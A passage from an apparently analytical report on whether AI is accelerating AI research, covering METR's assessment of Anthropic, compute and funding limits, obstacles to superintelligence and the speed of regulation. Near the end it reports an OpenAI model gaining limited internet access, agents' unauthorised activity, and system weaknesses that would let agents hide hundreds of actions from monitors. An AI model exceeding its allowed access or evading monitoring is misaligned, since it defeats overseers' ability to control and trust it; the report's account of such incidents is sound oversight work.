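The first explanation would make Anthropic's acceleration look larger than it was. Suppose its models' scores now rise by 30 points a year, up from a measured 16. Progress would appear to be 1.9 times as fast as before. But if the old models were really improving by 21 points a year and the tests missed some of it, progress is only 1.4 times as fast. METR also lists reasons why Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case some of the recent gain could be catching up.

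Another limit is that the AECI covers well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade, so the doubling may not extend to messier work. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, so they may miss some of the latest improvement.

METR could also be too cautious. Some growth rates appear to have risen further in recent months, and the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' practical effects. The staff who worked on the assessment did not fully agree on how to weigh all this, but most thought that progress had about doubled.

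### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of Anthropic's acceleration. If the company used to make one year of progress per year and now makes two, that guess attributes 0.8 of the extra year to AI and 0.2 to other causes. Without AI, the company would be progressing at 1.2 times its old rate, so AI makes it about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, a little less than a doubling. If the company were progressing at only 1.3 times its old rate, the same calculation would give an AI contribution of about 1.2 times.

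Something other than AI seems to have started the acceleration. In April, Anthropic wrote that it was confident the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview came from human research. It had interviewed the people responsible, who said they had made the advances without significant help from AI. METR thinks that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since.

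Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, considers other obvious causes of the acceleration, such as a burst of hiring, a large new source of data or a major discovery. Any of them might have started it, but METR did not think they could explain why it had lasted. That is a reasonable argument against a single discovery, which would normally raise scores only once, but a weaker one against a series of discoveries, and readers cannot see how METR ruled out a series.

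METR submitted a report of about 100 pages to Anthropic and then had to publish without most of the evidence it had found most informative. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, several intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, accepted that the removals make the work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that explaining exactly what was driving the acceleration would be commercially damaging and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

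Thezvi thinks METR is implying that the redacted evidence is stronger than the public evidence. It may be, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine them. The redacted evidence therefore should not count as proof.

According to thezvi, the METR team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. This gives some reason to trust METR's judgement, because people who report something they did not expect are less likely to have found just what they were looking for. Thezvi is less impressed, because Anthropic had already estimated at least a 1.5-fold speed-up six weeks earlier.

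### What Anthropic concluded

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety policy, contains a threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress. In its August risk report, the company said it did not believe its models had reached it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought they could plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold already, and that the public risk report understated the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that the models seemed to have crossed the threshold.

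McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He promised that in the coming weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the speed of progress, including where it stood against the policy.

Five days later, the company told investors its conclusion. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had said in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes an amendment of 10 November in which the company said it had now determined that the threshold was met. It had based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, although the assessment was uncertain.

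As Zinner notes, both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. The amendment is useful evidence because a company takes a legal risk if it misleads investors, though a statement about expected models is harder to prove false than one about existing models. The amendment is not the full analysis that McCandlish promised.

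In a 30 November essay quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI could not yet build its own successor but might be able to "in the near future".

### How the companies measure automation

*Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) describes measures Anthropic published in September of the share of its research done by AI. Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to decide how much of it Claude had led. Todd, quoted by thezvi, extrapolated the figures and projected that Claude would be leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

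The share of work that AI leads is a poor measure of how fast research is going. If Claude finished its 26 per cent instantly and everything else took as long as before, the work would be only 1.35 times as fast. METR's estimate of a doubling is plausible only because AI also helps people with the rest of the work, as the staff said in their interviews. AI could also lead most of a company's projects without speeding up its research, if it replaced people who would have done them equally quickly.

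OpenAI announced in September that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and choose the priorities. Help Net Security reported that even when the agents succeeded at tasks of four to eight hours, people had to intervene in more than half of them. This is consistent with OpenAI's claim, since human interns need help too, but such a system is still far from one that can take over a research programme.

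Anthropic also found that each contributor merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. But AI often uses more lines than a person would for the same task, and people ask it for extra charts, tests and tools that they would never have bothered to write by hand. If AI uses 1.8 times as many lines, and half of the remaining code has little value, the eightfold increase shrinks to about 2.2-fold.

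### When the training run takes as long as before

Even if every line were useful, speeding up researchers would not speed up research by the same amount. In an imaginary ten-week project, a team spends two weeks choosing an experiment and interpreting the results, four weeks writing the code, and four weeks waiting while a model trains. If AI made the coding eight times as fast and the thinking twice as fast, the training run would still take four weeks.

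| Stage | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the experiment and interpreting results | 2 weeks | 1 week |
| Writing code | 4 weeks | Half a week |
| Training the model | 4 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Whole project | 10 weeks | 5½ weeks |

The people in this team now do six weeks of work in a week and a half. They could truthfully report that AI makes them four times as productive, yet the project is only 1.8 times as fast. If AI made them 12 times as productive, the project would take four and a half weeks, which is 2.2 times as fast. Speeding up their work further could never make the project more than 2.5 times as fast, because the training run would still take four weeks.

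A team can prepare the next experiment while the current one runs, but if the company's chips were already busy all year, the team cannot fit in any more four-week runs.

The actual proportions are unknown, and estimates of how much a productivity gain speeds up progress vary widely. Greenblatt has suggested a rule under which doubling the pace of progress takes a productivity gain of about 3.5 times. In April, Anthropic thought doubling it would take a gain of about 40 times, roughly ten times the fourfold gain its staff were then reporting.

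In METR's assessment, staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express notes that this was double what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. By Greenblatt's rule, a 12-fold gain would make progress nearly four times as fast, which is well above METR's estimate, while by Anthropic's April calculation it would make progress less than twice as fast. So either the staff are overestimating, or at least one of the conversions is wrong.

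### Developers who thought they were faster

There is good reason to doubt staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work. In the first half of 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers, who worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. The programmers took 19 per cent longer when they were allowed to use it, although they had expected it to cut their time by 24 per cent and still believed afterwards that it had saved them 20 per cent.

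Those programmers used tools from early 2025, and many had little practice with them. In a follow-up, METR estimated that programmers who returned from the first trial now finished tasks about 18 per cent faster with AI, though the plausible range ran from 38 per cent faster to 9 per cent slower. The experiment had also become harder to run because many programmers did not want to work without AI. Some held back the tasks for which they most wanted its help, and those tasks would probably have shown the largest gains.

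The later findings therefore describe AI's current effect on programmers better than the 2025 result does. But the 2025 result still shows that people can be wrong about whether AI helps them at all, even right after finishing the work, so an average self-reported gain of 12 times does not establish that the real gain is that large.

In a review published in May, before its own assessment began, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey that Anthropic had used to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to automate research. The sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of other evidence. In November, METR used staff surveys only as supporting evidence for the benchmark trend and warned that they were hard to interpret.

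Larger surveys have the same weakness. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers how they used AI at work, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. A bigger sample reduces random error but would not correct a mistake that most respondents make in the same direction.

### Research without a human in charge

Kirgis and colleagues tested a harder ability in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the people who wrote the original papers rejected both results. The team repeated one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

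Two papers are a very small sample, and Anthropic's internal models are newer than both models tested. Still, the November assessment does not refute this result, because METR was told that AI was speeding up research mainly as an assistant. An assistant that does the engineering well can save a lot of time even if its own papers would fail review. Kirgis and colleagues' result is a reason to doubt that AI could keep up the same pace if people stopped directing it.

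In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), Ramez Naam used the companies' own charts to question whether AI is rapidly improving itself. He read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, which would be surprising if it were. OpenAI's later figures, up to October, still look flat at 80 per cent reliability, but not at 50 per cent.

METR's findings weaken Naam's argument in another way. If AI speeds up research mostly by helping people, a company can make faster progress while its agents remain unreliable on their own, and charts of what the agents complete won't show much of the gain. But METR studied Anthropic, while these charts come from OpenAI, and the two companies may not be speeding up equally. An assessment of OpenAI with the same access METR had at Anthropic would test Naam's view much more directly.

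## What could delay superintelligence past 2030?

METR found no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's progress within twelve months. Most arguments that superintelligence will arrive after 2030 are about later years, when companies may run short of chips, power or money. Others are about abilities that today's tests barely measure.

### How long can computing power grow fivefold a year?

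The computing power used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 calculations. *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, published by Epoch in 2024, concluded that a run of 2 × 10^29 calculations would probably be feasible by 2030. Electric power would be the first limit, followed by chip-making capacity. Such a run would be 400 times as large as Grok 4's, and at fivefold growth a company would attempt it in about spring 2029. Going much further would take new power stations and many more chip factories.

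Part of the growth in training compute will probably stop sooner. Companies have made their training runs about 1.4 times as long each year, but Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile and that companies will reach that length around 2027. If everything else kept growing as before, training compute would then grow about 3.6-fold a year.

A leading company's computing power can grow faster than the world's supply of chips for a while if the company takes a larger share of that supply. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. The world's total tripled that year. More recently, Epoch AI found that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The table starts from a combined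 share of 20 per cent and shows when the two companies would need every AI chip in the world.

| Yearly growth, OpenAI and Anthropic | Yearly growth, world | They would need every chip by |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 3 times | Mid-2031 |
| 4 times | 2.5 times | Mid-2029 |
| 5 times | 3 times | Early 2029 |
| 5 times | 2.5 times | Spring 2028 |

They would have to slow down before then, because Google, Meta and many smaller firms want chips too. But a company can also give its largest training run more of the chips it already has. Final training runs took only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024. If a company's supply grew 2.5-fold a year, raising that share to 40 per cent would keep its largest run growing fivefold a year for two more years, but would leave a smaller share for the experiments that lead to better methods. Fivefold annual growth could therefore last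 until about 2028 fairly easily, and until about 2030 if companies gave up much of the computing power they would otherwise use for experiments.

Construction plans already suggest that growth in the computing power of the largest data centres will slow somewhat. The computing power of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. It lists xAI's Colossus 2 with the equivalent of 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips in July 2026, and Meta's Hyperion with 3.7 million in January 2028. If the earlier trend continued, a site as big as Hyperion would open about six months sooner. But companies may still announce larger sites, or spread a training run over several.

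Larger projects also take longer to build. In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, Epoch AI guesses that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between deciding to build and switching on, which would move the first trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035. That estimate assumed OpenAI's stock of computing power was growing 2.2-fold a year. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, OpenAI's spending on computing power now triples each year and Anthropic's quadruples, so 2035 looks too late, though longer lead times still cause some delay.

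Memory chips are scarce as well. Alderson reports in *Is the AI compute crunch here?* that the price of one common type rose from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025, and expects little relief before new factories open in 2028. In October 2026 Microsoft cut its planned spending for the year by $5 billion because suppliers delivered capacity late. Shortages like these usually end once manufacturers build new factories, so they are more likely to delay superintelligence by a year or two than by a decade.

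### Can the companies pay for it?

Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counted more than $210 billion of capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. In June, Epoch AI calculated that capital spending by these four and Oracle was growing by 70 per cent a year, while their operating cash flow was growing by 23 per cent. On those trends, capital spending would exceed operating cash flow at Google's parent, Alphabet, in early 2027 and at Meta in the third quarter of 2027.

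Free cash flow turned negative early at both Alphabet and Meta. Alphabet spent $5.9 billion more than its operations brought in during the second quarter of 2026 and $9.1 billion more during the third, according to Cai and Sriram (2026) in *Alphabet stock sinks as search woes cause revenue miss, cash burn worsens*. Phillips (2026), in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*, reported the same change at Meta in October.

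These companies are still profitable and can borrow. Alphabet plans to spend significantly more in 2027, and Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled in a year. But borrowing can cover a gap of billions much more easily than the sums that growth at the recent pace would soon require. Epoch AI estimates that once the leading developers can no longer take a larger share of the world's chips, fourfold growth would mean more than doubling the world's AI investment every year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, annual doubling would bring investment to $8 trillion in 2030, or seven to eight per cent of the world's current annual output.

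Investors would pay that much only if AI were already making the economy grow much faster. This is possible, since Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026. But if revenue growth slows to a normal rate for a successful technology, growth in computing power will slow too.

### Would slower growth in computing power slow progress?

In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord*, Ord predicts "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He told 80,000 Hours that halving a model's remaining error takes about a million times as much computing power. If computing power grows fivefold a year, a millionfold increase takes about eight and a half years. Models have become far more useful with much smaller reductions in error than that, but each further reduction takes vastly more computing power than the last.

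Scaling up reinforcement learning was a cheaper way to improve models while it was a small part of training. If it is 1 per cent of the cost of a model, a company can do ten times as much for 9 per cent more money. Once it is half the cost, doing ten times as much makes the whole model five and a half times as expensive. Ord expects the slowdown in 2027 or later because he thinks scaling will still bring some gains.

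*Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, projects that if AI hasn't become a transformative commercial success by about 2029, growth in the computing power used for training will fall to between a third and a quarter of its present rate. Repeating the growth of the first six years or so after ChatGPT would then take another 20 to 25 years.

*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* replies that progress doesn't depend only on spending. Better algorithms make the same computing power go about three times as far each year, and better hardware adds a factor of 1.4. Even if AI's share of the economy stopped growing, effective computing power would still grow 4.2-fold a year. It now grows about 15-fold a year, because the computing power used for training grows fivefold and algorithms improve threefold. A thousandfold increase would therefore take just under five years instead of two and a half,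 so progress would run at roughly half its current speed.

That may be too hopeful, because algorithms might improve more slowly as well. If all algorithms improved only as fast as those for small models, about 1.5-fold a year, a thousandfold increase would take more than nine years. The evidence from Anthropic favours the optimists for now, since its progress sped up without faster growth in computing power. But the company was still adding plenty of computing power, and nobody has seen what happens to algorithmic progress when that growth stops.

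### Do the models need human experts to teach them?

Dwarkesh Patel objects that AI learns from exercises written by paid specialists, and his objection applies to ordinary progress as well as to an intelligence explosion. He told Ryan Greenblatt on the Dwarkesh Podcast that companies have built an industry worth more than $10 billion to supply these exercises, and he thinks coding models would have been very hard to improve without it. No such exercises exist for running a chip factory or getting a bill through Congress. He cited a report that Google was paying nearly $2 billion for Mechanize, which makes training exercises. Patel is an investor in Mechanize, as his podcast disclosed in an earlier episode.

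Greenblatt thinks the experts matter less. AI now helps write the exercises, and he suspects that many are quite unlike the work models do for customers. If so, models are already applying their skills to tasks they weren't trained on. Patel and a student, Jerry Han, are training models on current data with older algorithms and on older data with current algorithms, to find out whether data or algorithms have improved more. Their results may not settle the argument, because Greenblatt thinks most of the improvement in data comes from better filtering of the internet, which doesn't require experts.

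Mathematics is the best test so far of whether a model can go beyond the answers specialists give it. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems. The best model solved about 5 per cent of them in July 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6 per cent of a corrected set in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In October OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026). Where these manuscripts solve open problems, no specialist could have written out the answer for the model to copy.

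But mathematicians can check a proof without trusting its author. Many of OpenAI's manuscripts include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step, and the company warns that the others could contain errors. The results are strong evidence that AI can go beyond what experts have shown it when the answer can be verified, but they provide little evidence about how it would deal with chip factories or Congress.

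Patel also notes that in mathematics, AI has found proofs and counterexamples but has invented nothing like group theory, which gave mathematicians a new way to think about symmetry. Greenblatt calls AI's current efforts "baby's first new theory" and expects steady improvement. He also thinks machine learning needs fewer deep ideas than mathematics does, because its most important concepts take minutes to explain. In his view, AI still lacks researchers' feel for which experiments will work.

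### Can AI learn on the job?

A person who joins a company is usually much more useful after a year, whereas a language model doesn't ordinarily change as it works. It can read its notes and earlier messages, but only a limited number at once, and the next copy has to start again from whatever somebody wrote down. Patel thinks this is a serious handicap.

Greenblatt expects companies to overcome it by training models in thousands of unfamiliar situations with limited resources, where they have to work out what is going on and recover from mistakes. With enough of this training, a model might become a good engineer at the chip maker TSMC by reading and trying things there, even if its training never included a chip factory.

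ARC-AGI-3 tests a small version of this skill with simple games that have no instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5 per cent. Claude Opus 5 reached 30 per cent in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 per cent in September, as the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

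On the same day, Astra scored 99.9 per cent when it ran inside software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory. The extra 37 points came from better handling of that memory, with no change to the model. This is a good reason to think that some of the weakness in learning on the job is an engineering problem, and companies tend to solve engineering problems quickly.

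The games in ARC-AGI-3 are short, though, and respond immediately to every move. Learning a job can take months, and much of what a new employee learns comes from colleagues or from mistakes that show up long afterwards. A model could score 100 per cent on the benchmark and still not get better at its job over a year.

### Are language models the wrong route?

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs its rival Safe Superintelligence, thinks today's models generalise much worse than people do. In November 2025 he told Patel that they resemble a student who becomes the world's best competitive programmer after 10,000 hours of practice. Most people would expect a better career from a second student who does nearly as well after 100 hours. Sutskever thought a system that learns as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away and would take new research as well as larger computers.

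The 2026 results in mathematics count against the simplest version of this view, because solving open problems takes more than practicing on solved ones. They don't refute the view entirely, because a model may still need thousands of times as much practice as a mathematician. If so, it will do badly in fields where little practice is available.

Yann LeCun goes further and calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). He has calculated that a four-year-old has taken in at least as much data by sight as the largest language models get from text. Most of what the child learns, such as how objects fall and what people can lift, is rarely written down. LeCun therefore wants systems that learn to predict what will happen in the world and use those predictions to plan.

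He has also argued that a language model's errors accumulate, because it writes one token after another and any of them can make the rest go wrong. If one token in 100,000 contained a fatal mistake, a run of 500,000 tokens would succeed less than one per cent of the time. This argument looks weaker now, because models complete research engineering tasks of about that length far more reliably, so they must be catching most of their own mistakes.

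LeCun's point about the physical world is harder to test. Mathematics consists of symbols, and the games in ARC-AGI-3 take place on small coloured grids, so results in either don't show whether a language model can learn to run a laboratory. But even if he is right, language models that are good at AI research might help to find the method that replaces them, which would shorten the delay.

### Work that nobody can check quickly

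AI has advanced fastest in mathematics and code because a program can check each attempt quickly. If each check takes a second, one computer can check more than 30 million attempts in a year. A laboratory that runs 1,000 two-week biology experiments at a time gets 26,000 results a year. A chief executive testing a five-year strategy gets one result in five years and can't be sure how much of it was luck.

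The gap between easily checked programming tasks and research tasks is already large. Greenblatt predicted in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that by the end of 2026, models would succeed half the time at programming tasks that take a person years or even decades, provided the work was easy to check and needed few new ideas. On OpenAI's in-house research tasks, models in October succeeded half the time at work that takes a person about two and a quarter hours.

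Laboratory science will probably come next, since experiments give clear answers and companies can run more of them at once. Management and strategy are much harder. Patel doubts that anyone can build a training exercise for negotiating a trade deal or running a profitable business, because both take months and depend on how other people react.

Greenblatt still expects skills to carry over to work that is hard to grade automatically, such as essays. He thinks models write essays much better than GPT-4 did, and he can't think of a kind of intellectual work in which models haven't improved at all. This shows that some skill carries over, but not that enough will, since models that were excellent at programming still designed no clearly useful tests for METR.

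He also argues that AI could transform the world without mastering politics or business, if it became good enough at designing chips, robots and factories. Patel compared this to arriving in the eighteenth century with steamships and machine guns but no idea how Parliament works. Such an AI would not be a superintelligence by this report's definition, because people would still outperform it at a lot of important work. But it could still be very hard to control, so slow progress at uncheckable work might delay superintelligence by many years and the danger by less.

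### Is there one scale of intelligence?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea of a single scale running from today's AI through the best human researcher to superintelligence. Abilities differ from task to task, and in their view few real tasks resemble chess, where machines could far surpass people. In many others, they argue, chance limits performance and trained people are already close to the limit. They predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than teams of trained people at forecasting events such as elections.

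Astral Codex Ten now reports that AI equals or beats top human forecasters on ordinary questions. The prediction allows for AI to match them but not to beat them by a wide margin, so forecasting tournaments over the next few years will be a fair test of it.

Their argument is strongest against the strict definition. No machine can greatly outperform people at noughts and crosses, because a person can already play it perfectly. If enough valuable work is like that, no machine will ever greatly outperform people at essentially all tasks. But a machine could have an enormous advantage without being far better at everything. Millions of copies that work day and night, share what they learn and are slightly better than the best person at most jobs could outdo any human organisation, even if none of them could predict an election much better than a good pollster.

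### Erdil's twenty years

Ege Erdil, who worked on forecasts at Epoch AI before co-founding Mechanize, has made the most detailed case for a late date. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, April 2025) gives a median of about 20 years until AI can do all remote work, and about a 30 per cent chance that this happens within ten. That milestone is closer to AGI than to superintelligence.

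Erdil extrapolated revenue instead of test scores. People who could work remotely earn roughly $20 trillion a year worldwide, so AI that replaced them all might bring in about that much. If Nvidia's revenue kept growing at a constant percentage rate, it would reach that level in seven or eight years. Erdil expected growth to slow long before then, as it did for internet companies. Their revenue doubled about ten times in the 1990s, but after inflation it has doubled at most twice since.

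A software-only intelligence explosion could break that pattern, but Erdil thought it unlikely, partly because research needs experiments. He gave about a 10 per cent chance that algorithmic progress would speed up tenfold within a decade without much new computing power. Anthropic's doubled pace is a step towards that but still far short of it.

He also expected AI's speed advantage to shrink as the work got harder. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about 1,000 times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at open-ended research on the web. He therefore thought that replacing all remote workers might take about as much computing power as all human brains together, which he put at 10^25 calculations a second. Nvidia's chips could together do about 4 × 10^21 at the end of 2024. If capacity triples every year, as it did in 2025, it will reach his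 figure in early 2032. If it grows 2.5-fold a year, it will get there in mid-2033. His date of about 2045 therefore depends on growth slowing a good deal. That is plausible for the financial reasons above, but the slowdown has hardly begun.

One piece of Erdil's evidence is now weaker. In early 2025, AI revenue was about $10,000 a year per H100-equivalent chip, no more than when ChatGPT appeared, and he saw no reason to expect a dramatic rise. Anthropic was close to that figure at the end of 2025, with revenue of $9 billion a year and probably a little over a million H100-equivalents. Three months later, its annualised revenue was $30 billion. At $10,000 per chip, it would have needed three million chips to earn that much, and its computing power almost certainly didn't triple in that time. Anthropic is only one company, and an unusually successful one, but Erdil thought this kind of acceleration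 would come only after AI had automated much of the economy.

### Years or decades?

If computing power grows more slowly, the remaining progress toward superintelligence will take longer, so the delay is longer the further away superintelligence is when the slowdown starts. In the table, the slowdown starts in January 2028. In the middle column, investment stops growing faster than the economy, but algorithms keep improving threefold a year. In the last column, they improve only 1.5-fold a year. Neither column allows for AI speeding up research.

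| Progress still needed, at today's pace | Investment levels off | Algorithms slow down too |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | Late 2031 | Spring 2035 |
| 5 years | Mid-2037 | Spring 2046 |
| 10 years | Late 2046 | Mid-2064 |

Someone who expects superintelligence at the end of 2029 would therefore move the date two to five years later, while someone who expects it in the late 2030s might have to add decades. A temporary shortage of memory chips or power would matter much less than a lasting fall in investment.

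A need for expert data would probably delay superintelligence by years rather than decades, because companies can buy more of it, one field at a time. Poor learning on the job might also delay it by only a few years, judging by how fast scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose once companies worked on it. If Sutskever or LeCun is right that the field needs a different method, the delay could be anything from a few years to decades, because nobody can predict when someone will discover one. Progress after the discovery may be quick. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and ChatGPT appeared five years later.

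A delay of decades is most likely if skill at checkable work doesn't carry over to management, politics and strategy, because AI would then have to learn those skills from real events, no faster than the events happen. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the limits on how well many tasks can be done, superintelligence in the strict sense may never arrive.

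## Can institutions keep up with so fast a change, or slow it down?

If none of these delays comes in time, legislatures, regulators and company boards will have to control AI systems that change faster than these institutions usually act. An institution needs some minimum time for each step of noticing what a technology does, deciding what to allow, enforcing the decision and correcting mistakes. According to the argument from speed, control fails when AI's capabilities change substantially before the institution has finished these steps, because its rule then fits systems that developers have already replaced.

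If the four steps take *T* months in all and AI's time horizon doubles every *D* months, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(*T*/*D*) before the institution finishes. For a two-year process and a four-month doubling time, that is a factor of 64. If progress ran at half the speed, doubling every eight months, it would be a factor of 8. Slowing AI progress, even without stopping it, can therefore help a slow institution a great deal.

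### A missile crisis in 31 hours

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) of Forethought imagine all the new ideas and technologies of 1925 to 2025 arriving within ten years. The Manhattan Project would start in October 1926, and the United States would bomb Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that they would have taken a quite different and far riskier course if they had had to decide within 24 hours.

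AI would speed up research much more than it would speed up human thought, conversation or official timetables, so the result would not just be the same history happening faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this difference with a second comparison, in which the century's technology arrives on its real dates but everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

A real example is the COVID vaccine made by Pfizer and BioNTech. The US drug regulator, the FDA, held a key meeting on emergency authorisation almost a month after the companies announced their final trial results. One possible reason is that the FDA has to announce such meetings at least 15 days in advance. Cleverer officials could not have shortened this notice period, which gives outsiders time to prepare. Many government delays serve a similar purpose, which would be lost if they were removed.

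The comparison with the missile crisis assumes that AI makes technology advance ten times as fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is likely, but it depends on AI taking over research. They also expect mathematics and computing to speed up more than fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development. Medicines regulators might therefore keep up for longer than whoever regulates software.

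### How long does a law take?

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021. The Commission could enforce the act's rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, from August 2026, five years and three months later. At seven months per doubling, a little slower than the average since 2019, METR's time horizon would double about nine times in that period, growing roughly 500-fold. METR measured faster growth between GPT-3.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, with nearly eleven doublings in about four years.

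The act's detailed duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as choosing whom to hire, were due to start in August 2026. The EU has postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The first delay is 16 months, long enough for four doublings at the recent rate of one every four months.

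American states have moved faster. In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which covers the developers of the most advanced models. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's audit requirement starts in 2028.

The table shows how much the time horizon would grow during processes of different lengths.

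| Length of the process | Doubling every 4 months | Every 7 months | Every 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 times | 1.5 times | 1.2 times |
| 18½ months (RAISE Act, from passage to effect) | 25 times | 6 times | 2.5 times |
| 5 years 3 months (EU AI Act, general-purpose models) | About 60,000 times | About 500 times | 23 times |

The largest figure should not be taken literally, since 60,000 times Mythos's 16 hours is nearly 500 working years, and nobody could test an AI on a task that long. Calendar time is a better guide. A law proposed in December 2026 would become enforceable in spring 2032 if it took as long as the EU AI Act.

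But legislators don't have to rewrite a law every time AI improves. A duty to report serious incidents applies to next year's models as well as this year's. The EU act also lets the Commission change the amount of training compute above which it presumes that a model poses a systemic risk, without a new act. The 500-fold growth mainly shows how little anybody could have known in 2021 about the systems the act would cover. The Commission's original proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. The long procedure helped in this case, because it gave legislators time to notice the gap and add rules during the negotiations.

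### Who finds out first?

AI companies use their strongest models internally before outsiders see them, so a regulator who tests only released models will underestimate what AI can already do. METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress, for example, relied partly on three models that the company had not released. If time horizons double every four months, an internal model that is three months ahead of the public ones has a time horizon about 1.7 times as long.

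News from inside a company can also take weeks to get out. OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models in September after one of them gained limited access to the internet. It resumed on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For three weeks, anyone relying on OpenAI's last announcement would have thought training was still paused.

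The day before that announcement, METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. OpenAI has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, as part of a review it began after the Hugging Face incident in July.

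Paul Christiano complains that AI companies hold the key information about AI progress, Infobae reports. Even when METR saw Anthropic's private data, it had to leave much of the evidence out of its published report, so a legislature that wants to act on that evidence has to trust METR's summary of it.

Reporting deadlines can shorten the first step. The RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident once they have established that one occurred. This will help only with incidents that developers notice.

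An official response takes longer. The portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, was breached in June 2026, and the hearing on the breach took place in October. A time horizon that doubles every four months would have doubled in that time. A hearing can establish what went wrong and who was responsible, but any new rule has to come afterwards.

### Pauses lasting days or weeks

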